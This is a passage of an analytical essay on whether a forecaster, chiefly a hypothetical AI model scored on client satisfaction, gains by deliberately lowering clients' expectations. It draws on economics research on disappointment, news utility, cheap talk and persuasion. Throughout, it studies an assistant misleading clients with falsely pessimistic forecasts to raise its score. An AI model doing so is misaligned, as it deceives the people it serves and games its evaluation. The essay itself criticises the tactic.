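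The argument doesn't require lowering the forecast to be easier than improving the job. An optimizer that can do both may do both. It will keep lowering the forecast as long as the gain in score outweighs the drawbacks, however easy improvements are. The comparison matters mainly when the optimizer has to divide limited time or money between the two. The drawbacks of lowering the forecast become significant if someone penalizes inaccurate forecasts, or if the forecaster itself cares about being honest.

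### Does anything else fall with it?

Nothing in Bell's theory stops people from lowering their expectations, so Gollier and Muermann objected that everyone would choose the most pessimistic expectation possible. Their model adds the pleasure of looking forward to something good. When that pleasure has zero weight, the best expectation is the lowest possible payoff.

For a business, the most obvious loss from lowering expectations is customers. In Kopalle and Lehmann's model, a firm sells in two periods. Advertising higher quality brings in more buyers at first, but disappointed buyers are less likely to return. With parameters estimated partly from the tire data, the firm makes the most profit by selling tires that last 37,500 miles and advertising 45,000, an overstatement of 20%. At the best price and tread life, raising the advertised figure from 20,000 to 60,000 miles increases the chance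 of a first purchase from 25% to 29%. A second-period purchase is most likely when the firm advertises about 40,000 miles. If it advertises much less, it loses later sales too, because fewer people have tried the tires.

Understatement becomes more attractive when later sales bring in most of the profit or when customers react more strongly to the gap between quality and expectation. It also becomes more attractive when customers trust the advertising more, because a trusted claim moves expectations further and exaggeration then causes more disappointment later. Kopalle and Lehmann found this effect of trust less intuitive. When they gave MBA students such decisions, the answers matched most of the model's predictions, but the students went against this one by choosing to advertise higher quality when advertising worked well.

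A loss of this kind may limit deflation without preventing it. Suppose the client in the job example hires the assistant only if they expect at least 50 points. Forecasting 40 would now lose the client, but forecasting 50 scores 65, which is still better than the score for forecasting 60. If the client has already committed, as a hospital patient or an employee with assigned software often has, the assistant doesn't have even this reason to avoid a lower forecast.

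### When high expectations pay

Whether lowering or raising expectations improves the score depends on what the designer measures. Morabito and colleagues' participants moved their ratings towards the models' real abilities after using them. Undersold users became more positive and oversold users less positive, but the oversold users still gave higher ratings at the end, even though they had used weaker models on average (the best models can't be oversold).

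A company that wants high final ratings would therefore have a reason to oversell its model, while one that wants ratings to rise with use would have a reason to undersell it. Asking users whether the model exceeded their expectations also favored underselling, but the effect was clear only in the acronym task. The formula at the start of this section leaves out the effect on final ratings because it treats x as fixed, whereas people's expectations can affect how good the result seems to them, as they did with the pain forecasts.

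An expert who earns money by selling a treatment may also want the client to have high expectations. In *Strategic framing to influence clients' risky decisions* (De Jaegher, 2019), the expert truthfully tells the client the possible outcomes and their odds but chooses the reference point against which the client judges them. The client doesn't realize that another reference point was possible. As in prospect theory, the client avoids risk when choosing between gains and seeks it when choosing between losses.

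Suppose a patient who does nothing is certain to have a health of 60. A costly cure leads to 80 if it works and 40 if it fails, with even odds. Let a gain of g points feel like √g and a loss of the same size feel like −2√g.

| Reference point | Value of doing nothing | Average value of the cure | Client's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.5 | 3.2 | do nothing |
| 60 | 0 | −2.2 | do nothing |
| 80 | −8.9 | −6.3 | buy the cure |

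If the expert presents 80 as normal health, doing nothing means a certain loss and only the cure offers a chance of avoiding it, so the client buys the cure. In De Jaegher's general result, an expert selling a risky cure sets the reference point above the outcome of doing nothing, often at or near the best outcome.

An expert selling prevention has the opposite problem, because buying is the safe choice and refusing is the gamble. The expert does best to set the reference point between the worst outcome and the safe one if the client is only mildly loss averse, and at the safe outcome if the client is strongly loss averse. Setting it at the safe outcome makes the bad result of refusing look like a loss.

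The cure in the example is no better on average than doing nothing, so a client who dislikes risk is worse off buying it. De Jaegher notes that the framing may wear off if clients have time to think or talk to their families. The framing is more likely to work for decisions that clients face rarely and have to make on the spot, such as whether to let a dentist perform a root canal.

The expert in this model earns money from the sale, regardless of how the client feels afterwards. If the expert instead received the disappointment-sensitive score from the job example, a client who expected 80 and bought the cure would bring an average of 20 points. If the same client had expected 40, they would bring 80 points, so the expert would have a reason to lower the client's expectations once the sale was certain.

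## Whether a lowered expectation leaves people better off

An assistant that forecasts 40 instead of 60 for the 40-or-80 job scores 30 points more on average, but the client isn't necessarily 30 points better off. The score covers only the moment when the result arrives. The client also has to live with the forecast until then, and may base other decisions on it.

### Do people compare results with what they expected?

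Lowering an expectation can help the client only if people judge results against their expectations. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Reference Points and Effort Provision* by having 120 students at the University of Bonn do a deliberately tedious job, counting the zeros in tables of 150 digits. The students earned 20 cents for each correct table and could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, each student picked one of two closed envelopes, which they opened only after the work was over. One envelope paid whatever the student had earned, and the other paid a fixed sum of €3 for half of the students and €7 for the rest.

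The fixed sum doesn't change what one more table is worth, so under the standard model of effort both groups should have worked equally hard. That prediction changes if students want to avoid disappointment. A student who stops at €5 when the fixed sum is €7 will be disappointed if the envelope pays only the €5, while one who stops at exactly €7 gets €7 either way and can't be disappointed.

Students with the €7 envelope stopped at €9.22 on average, and those with the €3 envelope at €7.37. In both groups the most common choice was to stop at exactly the fixed sum. In the €3 group, 15% stopped at €3, compared with 1.7% of the €7 group. Abeler and colleagues also ran a version in which students always received their earnings and had a 50% chance of an extra €3. Stopping at €3 no longer protected them from disappointment, and only 3.3% did so. So the students in the original €3 group were probably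 not just copying a number from the instructions.

This experiment measured effort, not feelings, and later experiments have given the theory less support. *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* (Heffetz and List, 2014) separated the effect of receiving an object from the effect of expecting to keep it, and found little sign that the expectation mattered on its own. *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* (Gneezy, Goette and colleagues, 2017) used a similar effort task with more variation in the payments, and found that effort didn't always change in the predicted direction.

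Ratings of happiness are more direct evidence. For *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues had people make a series of risky choices and repeatedly rate how happy they were. Recent expectations and surprises explained the ratings, but a person's earnings so far did not. The result held among 18,420 people who played a smartphone version. According to the Max Planck Society's *Equation to predict happiness*, the original model came from 26 people, and the smartphone players could win points but no money.

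For a series of gambles, the model has this form, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* sets out in full:

happiness = baseline + a × recent expectations + b × recent surprises.

An expectation here is the average payoff of a gamble, and a surprise is the result minus that average. Happiness depends on both, with weight a on expectations and weight b on surprises, and recent gambles count for more than earlier ones. If a and b are both positive, a promising gamble makes people happier before they know the result, but makes any given result a less pleasant surprise. Lowering the expectation by one point takes away a points of happiness beforehand and adds b points afterwards, so the person gains overall only if b is larger than a.

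It may also matter which part of the forecast is too low. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward and the chance of getting it varied independently. Happiness depended on how surprising it was to win, not on whether the reward was larger than expected. If the same is true of ordinary jobs, understating the chance of success would affect a client's feelings more than understating how good a success would be.

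In *Temporal dynamics of real-world emotion are more strongly linked to prediction error than outcome*, Villano, Otto and colleagues (2020) followed university students as they received exam grades, a result that matters more to people. The gap between a student's grade and their own prediction was a better guide to their emotions than the grade itself. But these students had formed their own expectations. A low expectation that someone else has planted may work differently, partly because it can change how good the result seems.

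### When low expectations lower the rating

People's ratings can also shift towards what they expected, as they did with the pain forecasts and the oversold language models. Psychologists call this *assimilation*. The opposite effect, in which people exaggerate the gap between the result and their expectation, is called *contrast*.

Assimilation has two common explanations. One is that people dislike finding they were wrong, so they adjust their opinion of the product towards what they expected. The other is that they treat the expectation as a hypothesis and mostly notice evidence that confirms it. In either case, a customer who expected little may end up thinking less of a good product.

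Schiebler (2019), in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, combined the results of 183 samples totaling 46,228 people. People with higher expectations tended to be more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.29 overall, 0.33 for services and 0.23 for products. If the main effect of high expectations were to make outcomes look worse by contrast, the correlation should have been negative. How well people thought the product or service had performed was much more strongly correlated with satisfaction, at 0.65.

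Customers who felt that a product had beaten their expectations also tended to be much more satisfied (a correlation of 0.60). This is good evidence for disappointment models only if the two measures are distinct, which Schiebler doubts. Someone who agrees that a hotel was "much better than I expected" has more or less said that they liked it. When researchers instead subtracted the stated expectation from the rated performance, the correlation fell to 0.48.

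The 0.29 is also hard to interpret, because people expect more from better products and a cheerful person may give high marks both before and after. Assigning expectations at random avoids these problems, and in an experiment that did so, Schiebler found that only the product's performance affected satisfaction. Other experiments disagree with each other. *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction* (Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck, 2025) is a later version of the meta-analysis, with 184 samples, and its appendix, *Quantification and Moderator Analysis of Different Types of Disconfirmation Scales*, lists the individual studies. Two experiments by Ross and Kraft, with 160 people each, found correlations of −0.16 and −0.22 between expectations and satisfaction, which suggests contrast. Four by Chen-Yu and co-authors found correlations between 0.06 and 0.30.

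It is therefore uncertain how lowering expectations affects satisfaction on average, and the effect may well be negative. Schiebler even advises firms to exaggerate the quality of their products slightly, which is the opposite of deliberately lowering expectations.

### Announced waits in an emergency department

Waiting times are a better case for low expectations, because a patient can compare the forecast with a clock. Ansari, Debo and colleagues (2022), in *Under-Promising and Over-Delivering to Improve Patient Satisfaction at Emergency Departments*, built a system that predicts each patient's wait. They tested three forecasts:

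- the median, which the actual wait should exceed about half the time
- the 70th percentile, which it should exceed about 30% of the time
- the 90th percentile, which it should exceed about 10% of the time

*How to Boost Patient Satisfaction in Emergency Departments*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that satisfaction was 21% higher when patients heard a wait-time forecast than when they heard none, averaged over the three forecasts tested. The 70th-percentile forecast raised satisfaction the most, the 90th raised it less, and the median had no effect.

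Ansari and colleagues explain the pattern with two effects. A long announced wait lowers patients' satisfaction when they first hear it and while they wait. At the end, loss-averse patients compare the actual wait with the announced one. Announcing the 70th percentile instead of the median spares many patients a disappointment. By the 90th percentile, few disappointments are left to prevent, but every patient hears a longer estimate at the start.

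The design was fairly weak for a field experiment. Northwestern Engineering's *Boosting Patient Satisfaction in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports that the experiment ran for four weeks at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, with a different condition each week: no forecast, the system's estimate, an estimate 20% too high and one 40% too high. A quiet week or a good team on duty could therefore explain part of the difference. The hospital also has a financial interest in the ratings, because Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, ties some of its payments to them.

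Even so, patients didn't rate the most pessimistic forecast highest, though it would rank highest under the assistant's score. Their ratings apparently reflected some of the unpleasantness of hearing a bad forecast, which the assistant's score leaves out. The gain also may not last. Laurens Debo, one of the researchers, expects patients to learn to subtract the 30 minutes if a hospital always adds them.

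### Losing the pleasure of looking forward

Someone who expects a good result can enjoy the prospect for weeks, even if the result then disappoints. Gollier and Muermann call this enjoyment savouring. In their model, a person first decides what to do, using the true odds, and only then settles on an expectation y. Let U(x, y) be the satisfaction from getting x after expecting y. It rises with x and falls with y. The person chooses y to maximize

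k × U(y, y) + the average of U(x, y) over the possible results x.

The first term is savouring, which depends on how good it would be to get exactly what one expects, and k is its weight. The second term is satisfaction afterwards.

If U is the assistant's score from the 40-or-80 job, with η = 1 and λ = 2, then U(y, y) is y. The average score afterwards is 140 − 1.5y for any expectation y between 40 and 80. Raising the expectation by one point therefore adds k points of savouring and lowers the average score afterwards by 1.5 points.

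For any k below 1.5, including the case of no savouring, the best expectation is 40, the lowest possible result. For any k above 1.5, it is 80. A client with k = 2 gets a total of 170 points from expecting 60 and 160 from expecting 40. An assistant that lowers this client's expectation from 60 to 40 makes them 10 points worse off while raising its own score by 30.

This score is made of straight lines, so the best expectation jumps from one extreme to the other. With a curved U, it can lie in between. Gollier and Muermann calculate the best expectation for Allais's lotteries, giving equal weight to savouring and later satisfaction. A person with lottery C, which has a 99% chance of at least $1 million and an average payoff of $1.39 million, does best to expect about $857,000. With lottery A, which has a 10% chance of $5 million and an average payoff of $500,000, the best expectation is about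 $26,000. Some pessimism can therefore be good for a person who savours, but the right amount depends on the gamble and the person.

In a related model from Chen's *Optimistic versus Pessimistic* (2013), people should be optimistic only if the chance of success is above a cut-off. In the job example, a client with k = 1.2 does best to expect 80 if the chance of getting 80 is above 80%, and to expect 40 if it is lower. If savouring counts no more than later satisfaction (k = 1), loss aversion makes pessimism better unless success is certain.

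A longer wait gives people more time to savour their hopes, which raises k. Gollier and Muermann prove that a higher k never lowers the best expectation. People should therefore start out hopeful and become gloomier as the result approaches, and they often do. Chen describes an experiment by Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez in which students predicted their exam scores a month before the exam and several more times while waiting for the results. Their predictions went from optimistic to pessimistic as the results drew near. A forecaster who lowers expectations at the outset, to give them time to sink in, takes away the period when people most enjoy hoping.

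Gollier and Muermann show that information never makes a person in this model worse off on average, and can make them better off even when they have nothing left to decide, because someone who knows the odds more exactly can choose an expectation that suits them better. The model therefore doesn't support hiding the odds from people, although everyone in it may hold a biased expectation.

### The pain of hearing bad news

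Lowering an expectation can also hurt at the moment it happens. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009), gains and losses come from changes in what a person believes. *News utility* is the pleasure or pain a person feels when they change their beliefs about a future outcome. The model multiplies it by a weight γ (gamma) that ranges from 0, where advance news has no effect on how the person feels, to 1, where learning of a loss in advance hurts as much as learning of it on the day.

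Suppose a client rightly expects a result worth 60. The assistant says 40, the client believes it, and the result is 60 after all.

1. When the client hears the forecast, their expectation falls by 20 points. This is a loss, so it changes their welfare by −20γηλ.
2. When the result arrives, it beats the new expectation by 20 points. This is a gain, so it changes their welfare by +20η.
3. The total change is 20η(1 − γλ).

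An honest forecast would have brought no bad news and no surprise, so both changes would have been zero. The false forecast therefore helps the client only if γ is below 1/λ. If λ = 2, advance news has to matter less than half as much as a surprise on the day. With η = 1, the changes are as follows.

| Weight on early news (γ) | Bad news | Pleasant surprise | Change in the client's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
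| 0 | 0 | +20 | +20 |
| 0.25 | −10 | +20 | +10 |
| 0.5 | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| 1 | −40 | +20 | −20 |

An assistant scored only when the result arrives gains 20 points in every row, including the last, where the client is 20 points worse off.

Greater loss aversion makes the condition harder to meet, since 1/λ gets smaller. The result in this example was never going to disappoint, so the only loss comes from the forecast, which doesn't protect even people who hate disappointment.

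When the result is uncertain, a low forecast can prevent real disappointment, so the condition for the client to gain is looser than when the result is certain. Suppose the client knows the odds of the 40-or-80 job, and the assistant persuades them to expect 40. The score at the end rises by 30 points on average. The bad news subtracts 40γ points, because it takes away a 50% chance of 40 extra points and losses count double. The client gains overall if γ is below 0.75.

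An assistant may be able to help this client without misleading them. If it finds out early which result is coming and tells the client the truth, the news still hurts more on average than it pleases, but γ reduces both feelings. The job is then worth 60 − 10γ to the client, compared with 50 if they learn the result at the end. Early accurate news is better for any γ below 1, and Kőszegi and Rabin prove a more general version of this. When γ is above two thirds, early accurate news also leaves the client better off than the false forecast of 40 would.

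Correcting a falsely low forecast before the result arrives doesn't undo the harm. The client loses 20 points of expectation and then regains them, and if both pieces of news carry the same weight, the loss counts for more. Overselling is also harmful in this model, for every permitted value of γ. A client who rightly expects 60, hears 80 and gets 60 enjoys the good news, but the later disappointment outweighs it.

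Nobody knows how large γ usually is. Kőszegi and Rabin find it most plausible that news hurts less when the outcome is further away, but say there is hardly any evidence on this. They cite a study by Hsee and Tsai in which news about a near-future event could affect people more strongly than the event itself. That suggests a high γ for short waits, such as those in an emergency department. For a result that is months away, γ may be low enough for deflation to pass the test, but the client could also lose months of pleasant anticipation.

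There is some indirect evidence that changes in beliefs matter to people. In an experiment by Gneezy and Potters, people could bet on a lottery with a one-third chance of winning two and a half times their stake. They bet much less when they learned the result of every round than when they learned only the combined result of three rounds. This makes sense if each piece of bad news hurts, since a combined result hides some of the individual losses.

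### Choices that depend on the forecast

In the example so far, the client can only wait. If they still have a choice to make, a false forecast can lead them to choose wrongly.

Suppose the client in the job example can hire someone else who is certain to bring in 45 points. The assistant's job brings 60 on average, or 50 after subtracting the expected disappointment. A client who knows the odds would therefore hire the assistant, but one who believes a forecast of 40 hires the other person and ends up 5 points worse off, even with disappointment fully counted.

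The assistant may never find out about this loss, because a client who goes elsewhere doesn't rate it and its average score reflects only the clients who stayed. Patients who leave a hospital because they expect a long wait may lose much more than an hour of their time. Seyed Iravani, who worked on the waiting-time experiment, told Northwestern Engineering that hospitals shouldn't exaggerate waits so much that patients consider leaving without treatment. A survey of the patients who stayed would miss those who left.

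Excessive pessimism can also make people too cautious with money. In Chen's model, investors who don't realize they are pessimistic take fewer risks than they should. Those who know about their pessimism may take more risks than other investors, because they have already prepared themselves for a loss. A client who believes a false forecast is like the investors in the first group, because they can't allow for a bias they don't know about.

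Well-meant pessimism is easiest to defend when the person has no choices left to make. Suppose a patient has had an operation, will get the test results tomorrow, and has made no plans that depend on them. A doctor who sounds a little gloomier than the evidence warrants may spare the patient a shock, though the patient might well have lowered their own expectations by then anyway. If early news hurts only a little and the patient wasn't enjoying their hopes, the models above imply that the doctor's pessimism leaves them better off.

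But the doctor would have to know all this about the patient, and can't observe γ or k directly. The same gloomy forecast could relieve one patient and distress another. Forecasts also usually affect decisions. A patient who expects a bad result may call relatives home, cancel a trip or put off signing a lease.

An honest forecast can give people much of the same protection as a lowered expectation. A doctor can tell patients how likely bad news is, and those who want to prepare for the worst can do so. A hospital that quotes the 70th percentile of waiting times can tell patients that seven in ten people wait less than the stated time. Some patients will still hope to be among those seven and be disappointed, but they can also use the figure to decide whether to call a babysitter.

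## What happens when the audience knows the forecaster's motive

An assistant that forecasts 40 before every job scores 80 on average, but only if its clients believe the forecast. A client who knows how the assistant is scored has a reason to doubt a low forecast.

Suppose the client knows that both results of the 40-or-80 job are equally likely, that the assistant learns the result before giving its forecast, and that the assistant's score falls when the client's expectation rises. As before, η = 1 and λ = 2. The score covers only the moment when the result arrives, so early news carries no weight.

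### Beliefs must average back to where they started

*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. The client starts with a *prior*, here a 50% chance that the result will be 80. After hearing a forecast, the client compares how often the assistant would give it before a result of 80 with how often it would before a result of 40, and adjusts the odds by that ratio.

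Suppose results of 40 and 80 are equally likely. The assistant always forecasts 40 when the result will be 40, and half the time when it will be 80. The client knows this. Over 100 jobs, the client hears "40" about 75 times, and in about 25 of those cases the result is 80. After hearing "40", the client puts the chance of 80 at one third and expects 53.3. In the other 25 jobs, the client hears "80" and expects 80. The average expectation is 0.75 × 53.3 + 0.25 × 80 = 60, the same as before the assistant spoke.

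If the client knows the forecaster's habit, the client's expectations average 60, whatever the habit is. This follows from a general rule that a person's later beliefs, averaged over everything they might hear, must equal their prior. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, credit the rule to the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Curello and Sinander (2026), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, state the version for average results, in which a forecaster can produce any pattern of expectations that has the same mean as the results and is no more spread out. For this job, the client could expect 60 every time, or 40 and 80 half the time each, or something in between.

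A forecaster can't make a rational audience pessimistic on average. If a gloomy forecast lowers the expectations of the people who hear it, then not hearing it must raise the expectations of everyone else.

The forecaster can still choose who hears what, and a kind one may give some people worse news than their situation warrants. Lipnowski and Mathevet describe a patient who enjoys good news about their health but would rather not hear bad news that they can do nothing about. The best policy for this patient includes some false alarms. The doctor says "no treatment needed" only to healthy patients, but sometimes tells a healthy patient to take drastic steps, such as never smoking again. The good news is completely reliable, and a patient who gets the bad news can still hope that it is a false alarm. This works only if the doctor sets the policy before seeing the test results and can't change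 it afterwards.

### Why honesty scores 60 and deflation scores 50

Suppose first that the assistant can commit to telling the truth, and the client knows it. The client expects 80 when 80 is coming and 40 when 40 is coming. Nothing surprises them, so the score is 80 or 40, and the average is 60.

Now suppose the assistant can say whatever it likes once it knows the result. Whatever the result, the assistant scores highest when the client expects as little as possible. If "40" left the client expecting less than "80" did, the assistant would say "40" before every job. But the client knows this, so they learn nothing from hearing "40". They still expect 60, and the assistant scores 100 or 0, for an average of 50.

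Economists call statements *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making them and nobody can check them. An *equilibrium* is a situation in which each side does the best it can, given what the other side does. When the talk carries no information, as here, economists call the situation a *babbling equilibrium*.

| What the assistant does | What the client expects | Average score |
|---|---|---|
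| Always says "40", and the client believes it | 40 | 80 |
| Must tell the truth, and the client knows it | the actual result | 60 |
| Must say "40" before every 40 and half of the 80s, and the client knows it | 53.3 or 80 | 53.3 |
| Says whatever scores best, and the client knows it | 60 | 50 |

The motive to deflate therefore lowers the assistant's own score by 10 points. With a rational client, no policy can score above the 60 points that honesty gets, because any uncertainty the client still has lowers the average score, as in Bell's formula.

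A promise alone doesn't help, because the assistant would score better by breaking it as soon as it knew the result. Lipnowski and Mathevet suggest that commitment is realistic when a regulator sets the disclosure rule before anyone knows the facts, or when the law gives people access to the underlying information, such as patients' right to their laboratory results.

### When silence gives the answer away

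Evidence can substitute for a commitment. Suppose the assistant can't lie outright but can either show the client proof of the coming result or say nothing. It would like to show proof of a 40 and keep quiet about an 80. A client who knows this takes silence to mean 80, so the client learns the result every time and the average score returns to 60.

Well-meaning experts face the same difficulty in reverse. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much an expert should tell someone whose beliefs affect their well-being directly. In the version that Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, set out, a patient is about to have an operation that is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. The doctor knows which it is, can prove it, and cares only about the patient. Some patients want to know and others don't. For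 those who don't, the feelings before the operation are worth

a × p − b × (p − ½)²,

where p is the chance the patient puts on a low-risk operation. The first term is hope, and the second is the discomfort of having the question settled early.

Let a and b both be 4. The patient's feelings are worth 2 if the doctor says nothing and the patient still thinks the odds are even. They are worth 3 after good news and −1 after bad news, or 1 on average, so this patient is better off not knowing. But a doctor who has good news can raise the patient's feelings from 2 to 3 by sharing it, so she does. The patient then understands that a silent doctor has bad news, so every patient learns the truth, including those the doctor wanted to protect.

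This reasoning holds only if the patient is sure that the doctor knows the answer. *Emotional Agency* (Botond Kőszegi, 2006) shows that if the expert might not know, she can hide bad news by pretending to be uninformed. A manager may protect morale this way by keeping quiet about a project that is going slightly badly. If the project is close to failing, she may tell the team because they need to act on the news.

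The assistant could use the same cover to hide good news. Suppose it finds out the result only half the time and can't prove when it doesn't know. It shows evidence of a 40 whenever it has some, and otherwise says nothing. A client who hears nothing then sees a two-thirds chance of 80 and expects 66.7. The assistant's average score is 53.3, compared with 55 if it could commit to showing everything it found. The motive to hide good news still lowers the assistant's own score, though by less than before.

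### Advice from people who mean well

An expert can lose credibility without any selfish motive. In Kőszegi's main model, a doctor wants exactly what her patient wants but cannot prove what she tells them. The patient's utility is a weighted average of the outcome and how they feel while anticipating it, with weight w on the feelings. The doctor measures the patient's blood sugar. If it is healthy, the patient can live as before, and if it is too high, they should change their diet and habits.

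When a doctor recommends a change, the patient learns that something is wrong. In borderline cases, the doctor therefore prefers to say that everything is fine.

A numerical example shows how much harm this can do. The patient's condition s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with higher numbers better. A change of habits is right when s is below 0.5. The wrong choice makes the patient's outcome worse by four times the distance between s and 0.5. Feelings have a weight of three quarters and outcomes a weight of one quarter. In equilibrium, the doctor recommends a change only when s is below 0.25. At 0.25, reassurance raises the patient's expectations by one third and makes the outcome worse by 1. After weighting, both effects are worth 0.25, so the doctor is indifferent.

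Patients between 0.25 and 0.5 get the wrong advice, which lowers the average outcome from 0.5 to 0.375. Because patients know that the doctor reassures people too readily, their expectations match their outcomes on average, so the average expectation also falls to 0.375. Patients would have been both healthier and more hopeful with a doctor who ignored their feelings.

Kőszegi proves that the best available advice gets worse as w rises. Babbling is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one when w is above some cut-off. Below the cut-off, useful advice is also possible. In some cases the cut-off is so high that no weight exceeds it. The doctor errs towards optimism because hope counts in the doctor's favour, and the assistant errs towards pessimism because the client's expectation counts against the assistant. The listener discounts what both say because of these incentives.

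A public rule can also help here. Kőszegi argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a US government free to judge each case would have issued too few reliable terrorism warnings, for fear of frightening people. On this account, the Department of Homeland Security kept the threat level high even when it had little sign of danger, because it couldn't sustain an informative warning system. A forecaster may therefore always be gloomy because it has given up on being informative, even if no score rewards it for lowering expectations.

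### When loss aversion makes good news believable

Duraj and He (2024), in *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news*, study a sender who knows whether the outcome will be good or bad but can't prove it. The sender wants to maximize the listener's total news utility, which is the sum of how good or bad each piece of news feels. The listener has *diminishing sensitivity*, meaning that each extra bit of good or bad news matters less than the one before.

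Suppose a change of x in the listener's probability of a good outcome produces a feeling of √x when the news is good and −λ√x when it is bad. The listener starts at 50%, and the outcome will be bad. With λ = 1, hearing the truth right away produces a feeling of −0.71. If the sender first raises the listener's hopes to 75%, the listener feels +0.50 now and −0.87 when the truth comes out, for a total of −0.37. The listener feels better overall with false hope because the later fall from 75% hurts only a little more than a fall from 50%. But since the sender would give the same encouragement before either outcome, the listener learns to ignore it.

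Duraj and He prove that, without loss aversion, every equilibrium is worth no more to the listener than babbling, however many chances the sender has to speak. A small amount of loss aversion doesn't change this. In the square-root example, informative talk is possible only when the loss-aversion parameter λ is above 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

With λ = 3, for example, there is an equilibrium in which encouraging news raises the listener's probability of a good outcome to 78%. At that level, when the outcome will be bad, false hope and the truth hurt the listener equally, so the sender is willing to tell the truth some of the time. She gives false encouragement in 28% of bad cases, which makes 78% the correct belief. Listeners who hate losses more can therefore end up better off, because they can trust more of what they hear.

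The problem disappears when the feelings are linear, as in the job example. False hope then brings the listener no overall gain, so a kind sender has no reason to lie. The assistant deflates its forecast even in the linear case because its score leaves out how the client feels on hearing the forecast.

### Voters who hold a false claim against a candidate

Loss aversion can also restrain speakers who care only about themselves. *Reference Dependence and Politicians' Credibility* (Grillo, 2014) models two candidates who each know whether they are strong or weak and make a public claim about it. With some probability, voters then learn the truth about a candidate. A random swing in popularity follows before they vote.

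If voters care only about what they will get, every weak candidate claims to be strong, because getting caught lying is no worse for them than admitting they are weak. As a result, nobody believes the claims.

Loss aversion changes this. Suppose a strong candidate delivers 10 points more than a weak one, with η = 1 and λ = 2. Voters who believed both candidates were strong expected those 10 points. If one turns out to be weak, electing that candidate means giving up 10 points and feeling a loss worth another 20, so the candidate needs a popularity lead worth more than 30 points to win. A weak candidate who had admitted it from the start would need a lead of only about 25, provided popularity can swing widely, because voters would have allowed for a weak winner and would be less disappointed by one. A weak candidate with a lead between 25 and 30 would therefore win after admitting the weakness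 from the start, but lose if voters had first believed the candidate was strong.

Voters have to catch lies very often for this to keep candidates honest. With these weights and half of all candidates strong, the chance of detection must be above 91%, even in the most favourable case. Under Grillo's formula, the required chance is never below 50%. Babbling also remains a possible equilibrium, since voters can always ignore what candidates say.

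Strong candidates in this model gain nothing by understating their ability. Against an openly weak rival, a strong candidate who claims to be strong can win despite a popularity deficit of about 25 points, while one who claims to be weak and then surprises voters can overcome a deficit of only 20. The surprise pleases voters, but after the low claim they no longer see electing the rival as a loss. The assistant doesn't benefit from high expectations in this way, because its client can't switch to a rival after hearing the forecast.

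### Lowering expectations with an act

Actions can lower a rational audience's expectations even when words can't. *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2021) models an elected leader who can respect democratic norms or challenge them, for instance by attacking the courts. After a challenge, the leader either escalates fully or partly retreats. Most citizens dislike any challenge, but they don't know how extreme the leader is.

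Suppose respecting the norms is worth 60 points to a citizen, a challenge followed by a retreat is worth 50, and full escalation is worth 20. When citizens see a challenge, they think escalation and retreat are equally likely, so they expect 35. Gains and losses count equally, with η = 1.

| What the leader does | Value to the citizen | What the citizen expected | Value including relief or disappointment |
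|---|---|---|---|
| Respects the norms | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Challenges, then retreats | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| Challenges, then escalates | 20 | 35 | 5 |

A leader who challenges the norms and then retreats leaves the citizen 10 points worse off, yet the citizen rates this leader above one who never challenged them.

The citizens' beliefs are correct throughout. Their expectation falls to 35 because some leaders who make a challenge do escalate. Relief and disappointment cancel out on average, but different leaders cause them. The leader who retreats benefits from the fear that more extreme leaders create.

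The tactic works only if citizens are unsure which kind of leader they have. If they knew the leader would retreat, they would expect 50 after the challenge, feel no relief, and prefer a leader who respected the norms. Grillo and Prato prove that leaders are more likely to challenge the norms and then retreat when citizens are less certain of their leader's views. They argue that strong parties and independent media make this tactic harder, because both help people predict what a leader will do.

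The result also depends on citizens in the model forming their reference point after the challenge and before the leader's next step. If they still compared the retreat with the 60 they had before the challenge, it would be worth only 40 to them. The challenge must also do some damage that the leader can't undo. When leaders can fully reverse a challenge, all of them make one and most back down, so making one no longer separates moderate leaders from extreme ones.

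Grillo and Prato cite several cases that fit. In August 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, had Parliament suspended for five weeks, which 46% of the public opposed and 30% supported. His net approval fell from −7% in late July to −18% in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, Johnson accepted the ruling, and by the end of October his net approval was +2%. In Poland, support for the governing party dropped from about 40% to 35% while parliament considered a near-total ban on abortion, and recovered to 38% after the party withdrew its backing.

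These cases are weak evidence for the mechanism. Johnson also agreed a Brexit deal with the European Union that October, which may well explain much of his recovery. The Polish party ended up slightly less popular than before. Grillo and Prato also consider whether leaders are just testing how much the public will tolerate. They argue that a leader who retreats after a failed test should lose support sharply, and the polls don't show this.

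### Where real audiences differ

The argument that lowering a client's expectations is self-defeating depends on the client knowing the odds, knowing the assistant's motive and drawing the right conclusion from both. With real clients, any of these conditions can fail.

The client's beliefs average out to their own prior, which may be wrong. Suppose the client initially thinks that 80 comes only one time in four, when it actually comes half the time. If the assistant says nothing useful, the client continues to expect 50. The assistant then scores 65 without saying anything false, which is more than it would score by correcting the mistake.

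Clients may also discount too little. Suppose a client thinks the assistant hides half of the good results, when it hides all of them. On hearing "40", the client expects 53.3, and the assistant scores 60 on average, the same as an honest assistant, even though the client has corrected for half of the deception. Investors who hear from the same company every quarter can learn how far to discount its forecasts, but a patient who has only one operation can't learn from repeated forecasts.

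People's feelings don't always match their beliefs, either. In the pain experiment, forecasts still affected volunteers who knew that some of the forecasts would be wrong. Discounting a forecast won't fully protect a client who reacts to numbers they only half believe.

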